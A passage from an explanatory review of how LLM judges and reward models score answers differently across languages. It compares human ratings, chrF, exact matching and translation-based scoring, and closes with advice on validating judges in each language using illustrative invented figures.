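| Czechia, in Czech | 34 | 3 | 2 | 61 |
| Czechia, in English | 30 | 5 | 8 | 57 |
| Slovakia, in Slovak | 26 | 3 | 2 | 69 |
| Slovakia, in English | 25 | 6 | 7 | 62 |
| Ukraine, in Ukrainian | 32 | 3 | 3 | 63 |
| Ukraine, in English | 28 | 7 | 9 | 56 |

In 7% to 9% of English cases, the judge passed an answer that people rejected, compared with 2% to 3% of cases in the local languages. Of the answers people rejected, it passed roughly 10% to 13% in English and 3% to 4% in the local languages. In English it also rejected more of the answers that people accepted, so it wasn't simply more lenient.

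Disagreement between the raters might be to blame. An answer counts as correct only if both raters accept it, so if they disagree and the judge says "Yes", the table records a mistake by the judge. The share of answers on which two raters disagree is roughly

(1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

where κ is Cohen's kappa and p is the share of answers that each rater accepts. For questions about Ukraine, kappa was 0.84 in Ukrainian and 0.78 in English, so the raters would have disagreed on about 10% of the English answers. In that case, disputed answers could account for most of the judge's apparent mistakes. For Czechia, though, kappa was almost the same in both languages (0.91 in Czech and 0.90 in English), which implies that the raters disagreed on only about 5% of the English answers. Even if the judge had passed every one of those, 3 of the 8 percentage points would remain unexplained.

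Wordiness doesn't explain why the judge passed wrong answers either. Mistral's English answers failed the relevance criterion most often, but the judge passed only 8% of the wrong ones, the smallest share of any model.

The judge, LLaMA 3.3, was also one of the five models, so it may favour its own answers. It passed 18% of its own wrong English answers and 8% to 14% of the other models', and it rejected 8% of its own correct ones and 12% to 30% of theirs. But LLaMA 3.3 was also the strongest model, so its wrong answers may have been closer to the truth. The judge wrongly passed more answers in English than in the local language for all five models and all three countries, so favouring itself can't be the main cause of the difference between languages.

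chrF scores also match human ratings less closely in English, so the cause is probably at least partly in the English answers or ratings, not just in the judge. The raters were native speakers of the local languages and read English as a second language. A local name can also have several English versions, but the reference contains only one. For example, the reference calls a dispute over the name of Czechoslovakia "The Hyphen War", but a model might call it the "Dash War". Nobody has tested these explanations.

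These error rates are approximate. The detailed counts imply that the judge passed 36% of the English answers about Czechia from EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, while the main results give 31.5%.

### Exact matching for cultural questions

Accepting answers with a similar meaning can be a mistake. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) ran a competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, on everyday knowledge in more than 30 combinations of language and culture, with questions such as what schoolchildren in a country usually eat as a snack. They deliberately avoided scoring answers by semantic similarity, because if people somewhere have a croissant for breakfast, "cake" or "bread" is close in meaning but wrong.

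They instead required an exact match after clean-up that varied by language. The program reduced words to a basic form in Arabic and other languages with many word endings, and removed accents in Spanish, French and Greek.

The reference answers came from at least five local people per question, who each gave up to three answers. The organizers merged minor variants such as "apple" and "apples" but kept "fruit" and "mango" apart. Annotators also listed other names for the same thing, so "durén", "duren" and "buah duren" all counted as durian. People had therefore decided in advance which differences mattered, and a cosine similarity score cannot take those decisions into account.

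A correct answer gets no credit if none of the local people thought of it. The clean-up tools may also work better in some languages than in others. Still, the results show no general advantage for English. Excluding Singapore, 13 places had both versions, and GPT-4.1 scored higher in the local language than in English in 8 of them. In France it scored 78.6% in French and 67.4% in English, while in Ireland it scored 41.0% in Irish and 60.0% in English. The low Irish score may mean that the model's Irish is weak, but correct answers could also fail to match because Irish changes the first letters of words in certain contexts.

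The croissant example counts against embedding similarity more than against a judge. A judge can be given the whole list of accepted answers and a rubric that counts a broader category as wrong. The judge might still accept "bread", but Ousidhoum and colleagues don't report testing this.

Scoring by exact wording is a bigger problem when the evidence is in a different language from the answer. In *XHotpotQA*, Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026) built questions that require a model to combine paragraphs in different languages. For example, a question in Portuguese may need evidence in Swedish and Dutch. They warn that translators may spell a name differently in the question and the evidence, and that exact matching may miss valid variants of an answer.

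In Barati and colleagues' main result, models that wrote answers scored 12 to 24 points lower on token F1 when the evidence was in a different script, while a separate program that only had to select the right sentences lost less than 2 points. They conclude that language differences affect writing an answer more than finding the evidence. But a correct name in an unexpected spelling scores zero on F1, and a program that selects sentences doesn't have to spell any names. Some of the drop may therefore come from the scoring, and a judge that accepted alternative spellings could show how much.

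### Translating answers into English before scoring

Evaluators can also translate every reply into English and score them with the same English tools. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) did this in *Faux Polyglot* because they considered the available metrics for other languages too weak. They gave models two documents in different languages about an invented festival or war and checked which one each answer followed. For example, a planet is full of "minions" in one document and "wonders" in the other. After machine translation, they looked for such keywords in answers to narrow factual questions and used BERTScore with an English network for longer answers.

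Using a single English network avoids the baseline differences that arise when BERTScore uses a separate network for each language. But only non-English answers are translated, so only they can lose points to translation errors. If a Hindi answer says "minions" and the translation says "servants", the keyword is lost. Sharma and colleagues found that about 20% of answers matched neither document, and lost keywords may account for some of these. Their main comparison, which of the two documents an answer followed, is safer because translation can blur the facts from either one.

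To test whether translation changes the grades, Samway and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, grade replies both in the original language and in English translation. The grades were similar for most languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, but differed more for Zulu. Gemma graded the translated Zulu replies as more supportive of restricting rights than the originals, and gave them more grades at the extremes of the scale.

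Samway and colleagues suspect that the translation lost information, and another of their checks supports this. When they translated the English scenarios into each language and back with the same kind of software, the average cosine similarity with the original was 0.81 for Zulu and at least 0.92 for every other language. But the judge may also have misread the original Zulu, so only Zulu speakers could determine which set of grades is more accurate.

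Translating everything into English can also hide faults that a reader of the original reply would notice. An English reply to a Zulu question no longer stands out, and a fluent translation can correct bad grammar. Evaluators who translate replies should first identify the language of each one.

### Using a judge alongside the other scores

The best argument for adding a judge is that it makes different mistakes from the older metrics. The table shows the average English score minus the average local-language score for the five models in *CUS-QA*.

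| Questions about | People | Judge | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | −2.1 | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Slovakia | +2.2 | +4.5 | −3.1 |
| Ukraine | +0.6 | +4.7 | – |

Compared with human checking, the judge's scores favour English by 2 to 4 points, so anyone relying on them alone would overestimate how much better the models do in English. A chrF point doesn't correspond to a percentage point of correct answers, so only the direction of the difference can be compared. For Slovakia, chrF alone would suggest that the models do better in Slovak, but people marked more answers correct in English.

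People can check the answers on which the judge and the overlap score disagree. If the judge accepts a reply that shares no letters with the reference, the reply may be a good paraphrase or a correct answer in another language, or the judge may be wrong. Agreement is less informative because both methods can accept a wrong answer that closely resembles the reference. Judges may also score the same content differently in different languages, so adding one doesn't make scores comparable across languages.

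A sample of human ratings can correct the judge's average. If f is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

true share correct = (share the judge passes − f) / (1 − f − m)

For English answers about Czechia, the judge passed 38%, f is 8/65 = 0.12 and m is 5/35 = 0.14. The corrected figure is 35%, which has to match the human figure because the rates come from the same answers. The formula is useful when an evaluator has people rate a few hundred answers and applies the resulting rates to thousands more.

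The sample has to cover every language. If the formula used the error rates from the Czech answers, it would give 39% for the English ones, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 38%. The sample should also cover every model, because the judge passed 7% of Mistral's wrong English answers about Czechia but 23% of LLaMA 3.3's.

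## Tests of LLM judges on the same content in different languages

In *CUS-QA*, the judge accepted more wrong answers in English than in Czech, Slovak or Ukrainian, but the models had written different answers in each language. Testing whether language alone changes a verdict requires showing a judge the same answer in several languages. Studies that do this seem to disagree about which languages get higher scores, probably in part because some use bad answers and others use good ones.

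### Higher scores for languages with less text

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* uses questions that each have a better and a worse answer, in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. Four judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, LLaMA 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B) graded the answers from 1 to 5 without seeing a reference. The grading instructions were in the same language as the answer.

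The published averages cover only the worse answer of each pair. The table shows six of the languages, with each judge's scores averaged over four kinds of question.

| Language | Aya | Qwen | LLaMA | M-Prometheus | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.32 | 3.57 | 3.77 | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| Greek | 4.08 | 3.25 | 3.63 | 3.10 | 3.51 |
| Hebrew | 4.00 | 3.24 | 3.84 | 2.71 | 3.44 |
| English | 3.84 | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.92 | 3.25 |
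| French | 3.90 | 3.07 | 3.33 | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| Italian | 4.00 | 3.05 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 3.20 |

On average, the judges score the same content half a point higher in Hindi than in Italian, the widest gap between any two languages. Without Hindi, the range shrinks to 0.3 points. Hebrew ranks only seventh on average because the judges disagree about it, although the paper names it alongside Hindi as the most generously scored. The judges also disagree about English, which gets the lowest average of all 23 languages from Aya and Qwen but ranks fourth with M-Prometheus, the specialist grader among them.

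The study also tested four reward models: URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, BTRM-Qwen-2-7B, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, and each model gives an answer a single score for quality. They receive no grading instructions, so translated instructions can't affect their scores. On average they scored Greek highest and English lowest, and a language's score tended to fall as its share of web text rose (rank correlation −0.81). Greek, Hebrew and Hindi are "lower-resource" only in relative terms, since all three have far more text than a language like Yoruba.

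Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. English was among the three lowest in every test. The paper calls these frontier judges, but both are mid-sized models from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### A good ranking on a shifted scale

Developers usually check a judge or reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Like a correlation within one language, this measure cannot detect a shift in scores between languages. In the invented example below, a reward model adds 3 points to every Ukrainian score.

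| Question | English, better | English, worse | Ukrainian, better | Ukrainian, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −5 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 |

The better answer scores higher in every pair, so pairwise accuracy is 100% in both languages. But a filter that accepts every answer scoring above 0 lets through one of the five worse answers in English and three in Ukrainian, a difference of 40 percentage points.

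Skywork-Reward-LLaMA showed a similar pattern on safety questions. Its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but with one threshold for all languages, it accepted 23% of the worse answers in English and 67% of those in Ukrainian. For example, the worse answer to "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" accepted the question's premise. The model rejected this answer in English, with a score of −4.51, but accepted it in Ukrainian, with a score of 3.57.

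Acceptance rates can differ widely between languages even when pairwise accuracy is high. In the paper's tests, they differed by up to 34 points among languages with an accuracy above 95%. The paper's headline claim, that they can differ by up to 43 points while accuracy stays above 90%, combines figures from different tests. The 43 points come from a set of harder chat questions, but the paper lists accuracies only for ordinary chat and safety questions, where only one of the eight judges and reward models averaged above 90%.

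Subtracting each language's average score, which is equivalent to using a separate threshold for each language, cut the gap in acceptance rates from 33 to 12 points on average. Part of the remaining gap exists because English scores are more spread out than others, which a constant shift can't correct. Separate thresholds also require a program to identify the language, and text that mixes languages can be assigned the wrong threshold.

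### Uncertainty or missed faults

Why would a judge be more generous in a language it knows less well? *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* suggests that a model unsure of what good text looks like in a language holds it to a lower standard. The researchers measured uncertainty as the total surprise of an answer,

surprise = −Σ log P(token)

where P is the probability that the underlying language model gives to each token after reading the text before it. Across the 23 languages, average surprise and average reward score had a rank correlation of 0.81.

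These totals look wrong, however. Under LLaMA 3.1, Hebrew answers had an average total of 9,441 and English answers 3,603, but the averages per token were almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. Guessing at random among LLaMA 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would give an average of only 11.8 per token (the natural logarithm of 128,000), and a working language model should average far less than that. Whatever the cause, the totals for this model mostly reflect the number of tokens in a text, about 280 in Hebrew and 110 in English.

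Other measures of uncertainty don't have this problem. The researchers had Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 judge each answer five times and measured how much the five judgments differed in meaning. Languages with more varied judgments also tended to get higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. Uncertainty doesn't seem to explain everything, since knowing an answer's language still helped predict its score after controlling for surprise. Within a single language, three of the four reward models tended to give more surprising chat answers lower scores. But the last two results both rely on the doubtful totals.

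A simpler explanation is that the judges miss faults. Every scored answer was the worse of its pair, and a judge that handles Hindi poorly may not detect the faults in a Hindi answer. It should also miss the strengths of a good answer, so its scores should bunch together. Consistent with this, the spread of reward scores was widest in English (a standard deviation of 5.9) and narrowest in Persian, Turkish and Hindi (4.7). On chat questions, Skywork-Reward-LLaMA picked the better answer 99% of the time in English and 83% in Hindi.

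Invented numbers show what this would do to a comparison.

| | Worse answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| A language the judge knows less well | 2.6 | 4.5 |

A study would find the judge 0.6 points harsher on English if it scored only bad answers, and 0.3 points kinder to English if it scored only good ones. The two effects would cancel out for a model that answers two-thirds of the questions well. The researchers had to score the better answers to calculate pairwise accuracy, so publishing the average scores for those answers by language would test the idea.

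### What happens when the answers are good

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested nine ways of prompting four LLM judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B) in 27 languages. The judges scored mostly human-written reference answers from 1 to 5, giving more than a million scores in total. The low-resource group consists of 18 African languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Wolof.

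The table gives the average English score minus the average low-resource score for four of the prompts. A positive number means English scored higher. The translation column includes only human translations.

| Prompt | Translation | Summaries | Question answering | Maths | Published average | Average of these columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | +0.06 | −0.10 | +0.25 | −0.35 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
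| The same, plus a warning not to penalise other languages | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.79 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| Instructions in the answer's language | +0.21 | +0.09 | −0.26 | −0.47 | +0.01 | −0.10 |
| Reasoning step by step before scoring | – | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.54 | +0.21 | +0.21 |

Without machine translations into African languages, the average scores favour other languages over English for all seven prompts that the researchers used on translations. They favour English only for step-by-step reasoning and for a version that repeats the reasoning three times. The published averages favour English for seven of the nine prompts, which seems to contradict *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, but they include the translations, which have no English counterpart and may deserve their lower scores.

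Both of those owe much of their lead to maths, which had only eight problems per language. With maths also excluded, the nine gaps lie between −0.17 and +0.08. One study therefore shows a clear gap and the other almost none, rather than the two showing opposite biases.

Answer quality probably explains much of that difference. Average scores for question answering and human translation were above 4.5, so the judge had little room to favor any language with higher scores. The translation prompt also showed the judge a reference identical to the text it was grading. The question-answering gaps are also hard to interpret because the English and African questions came partly from different collections.

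The two studies also used different rubrics. Mehrabi and colleagues had the judges score specific criteria, such as relevance and completeness, before giving an overall grade. The earlier study asked only for a general quality score, which leaves a judge freer to apply a different standard in each language.

Both studies used Aya Expanse 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B, so a different choice of judges can't be the full explanation. But averaging over judges can hide large effects. Switching from English instructions to instructions in the answer's language raised the scores Gemma gave by 0.83 on average and lowered Aya's by 0.32. For Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so poor translations may partly explain these changes. Since *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* also used translated instructions, some of the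 differences between its four prompted judges may come from the instructions rather than the answers.

### Verdicts on correct answers

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked five LLM judges for simple verdicts on translated content. In one test, with about 1,190 questions in 11 languages, the judge saw a passage, a question and the correct answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The instructions were always in English. Another test did the same with 250 maths problems.

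They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater. Kappa averaged about 0.3 over all their tests, and they concluded that LLMs are not yet reliable judges of multilingual answers. But kappa can be close to zero even when nearly all the verdicts agree, because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is very high when a judge marks almost every answer correct. Mehrabi and colleagues had the same problem with their high scores.

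The formula used earlier to estimate how often two human raters disagree can also estimate, from kappa and the acceptance rate, how often a judge's verdicts on the same answer differ between two languages, on average. The last two columns show these estimates.

| Judge | Accepted, questions | Kappa, questions | Differing verdicts, questions | Differing verdicts, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.7% | 0.14 | 4% | 31% |
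| Aya Expanse 32B | 96.9% | 0.30 | 4% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.5% | 0.36 | 8% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | 9% | 20% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 0.07 | 31% | 41% |

GPT-4o is the most consistent judge on the questions when measured by kappa, and GPT-3.5 is one of the worst, but GPT-3.5 is more consistent than GPT-4o when measured by the share of verdicts that differ between languages. LLaMA 3.3 is inconsistent on both measures, although it did much better as the judge in *CUS-QA*, where it had a reference answer. All five judges often changed their verdicts on maths when the language changed.

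However, this test contains only correct answers, so a judge that accepted everything would be perfectly consistent and accurate. GPT-3.5's 97.7% may reflect good judgment or just leniency. Fu and Liu left out wrong answers because it is hard to obtain ones that match across languages.

Qwen 2.5 did not improve steadily with size across versions from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Asking GPT-4o for a short explanation with each grade helped a little, raising its kappa on the questions from 0.25 to 0.32.

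### Switching between English and Chinese

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, used 419 instructions that each come with two answers, one of them objectively better. GPT-4.1 mini translated everything into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges then picked the better answer, seeing each pair in both orders. In the table, a tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Right in English | Right in Chinese | Verdict changes with language | Verdict changes with order, in English |
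|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% | 9.3% |

All four judges were most accurate in English. Translating a pair of answers into Chinese changed their verdicts about as often as swapping the order of the two English answers did, so the judges were unstable even within English. Order mattered more with mixed-language text: swapping the answers changed an average of 18% of verdicts on mixed-language pairs, compared with 12% on English pairs.

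A judge can be more accurate in English without preferring English answers, so Yin tested for preference separately. The four judges compared the better English answer with its own Chinese translation, which should be a tie, and they called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. When they did choose, all four picked the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku picked the Chinese version in 15.0% of comparisons and the English version in 2.6%.

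The translations are the weak point of this experiment. GPT-4.1 mini was told to preserve every error, but no bilingual reader checked whether it did. If it corrected some of the worse answers, the pairs would be harder to tell apart in Chinese, and accuracy would fall even with a perfect judge. An automatic check for missing text and changed numbers flagged 19 items as risky, and leaving them out lowered the rates of changed verdicts only slightly. But that check would not have detected a corrected argument.

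The preference for Chinese could also be a preference for GPT-4.1 mini's wording, since the original English answers did not go through that model.

### Text that sounds translated

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested whether judges prefer text that reads like a machine translation. They took 200 reading-comprehension items in each of 30 languages and machine-translated the text into another language and back, which keeps the content much the same but makes the wording less natural. In one Chinese example, the human text uses the usual word for first class, "头等舱", while the machine version uses the odd "首等舱". The two versions differed in length by at most 5%.

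GPT-4o then chose between the human and the machine version in both orders. The researchers kept only the verdicts that stayed the same and calculated

bias = consistent verdicts for the machine text / all consistent verdicts

The bias was small in high-resource languages and much larger in low-resource ones. It also tended to be larger when the machine version's internal representation was closer to that of English text, or when a model could more easily predict the machine version from an English translation. These are correlations, so it is unclear whether either property causes the preference.

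The measure counts every win for the machine text as bias, so a value of 0.25 means the judge still preferred the human text three times out of four. A judge with no preference would get 0.5 if the two versions were equally good. Some of the "human" texts are translations by people, so the comparison isn't always with native writing.

The bias could still distort an evaluation, because a judge may not mark down a model's Nepali answers for reading like translated English, and may even rank them above a native speaker's answer. It might also explain some of the generous scores in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, where the English text was the original and all the other versions were translations. But the French and Italian versions were translations too, and they scored as low as the English.

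Zhang and colleagues also trained judges based on Qwen3 to keep information about these two properties separate from the information used for the verdict. On one test, the bias was 0.083, compared with 0.247 after ordinary training. On the 23-language collection, the 8-billion-parameter version picked the better answer 91.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the original Qwen3. The paper doesn't report whether its scores are on the same scale in every language.

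### Applying the advice to four languages

A survey of 33 papers, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), found that 23 of them had checked their judge against people or known labels in at least one language. Often this was not the language that most needed it. One paper built a judge of dialogue in five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. The survey makes four recommendations:

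- Validate the judge in every language it will grade.
- Keep people involved and report statistical uncertainty.
- Use other metrics where they work as well or better, and alongside the judge where possible.
- Consider culture and subject matter as well as language.

The survey also criticises reliance on a single judge. Fifteen of the 33 papers used only one family of models.

Suppose a model gives short answers to 5,000 questions in each of four languages (English, Czech, Hindi and Yoruba), and an evaluator wants to know how many are correct. Native speakers rate 200 randomly chosen answers per language. The evaluator uses their ratings to estimate the judge's error rates and apply the same correction as for *CUS-QA*. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the margins are approximate 95% intervals.

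| Language | Judge accepts | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Corrected share | Raters alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 10% | 5% | 71% ± 4 | 71% ± 6 |
| Czech | 66% | 5% | 5% | 68% ± 4 | 68% ± 6 |
| Hindi | 68% | 20% | 5% | 64% ± 6 | 64% ± 7 |
| Yoruba | 50% | 30% | 25% | 44% ± 14 | 44% ± 7 |

Hindi scores slightly higher than Czech in the judge's raw figures but lower in the corrected ones, whose margins of error overlap. In English and Czech, combining the judge's scores with the 200 human ratings gives a more precise estimate than the ratings alone. In Yoruba, the judge makes so many mistakes that correcting for them doubles the margin of error, so the evaluator should report the human ratings alone. An evaluator who had validated this judge only in English would have published 50% for Yoruba with a margin of error of about one point.

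A second judge from another company would help find doubtful answers, which the native speakers could then check. A majority vote protects mainly against picking a bad judge. When Fu and Liu combined LLaMA 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, kappa on the questions was 0.32, far above LLaMA's 0.07 but below Qwen's 0.36. Voting also can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as scoring Hindi too high.

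The evaluator should also keep chrF, because a very low score can reveal a reply in the wrong language that the judge accepted. But chrF needs more care in Yoruba, because writers often leave out tone marks, so a correct answer may not match the reference exactly. If the questions are about local food or customs, the raters need to know the place as well as the language, and the evaluator should report who the raters were and which dialect they speak.
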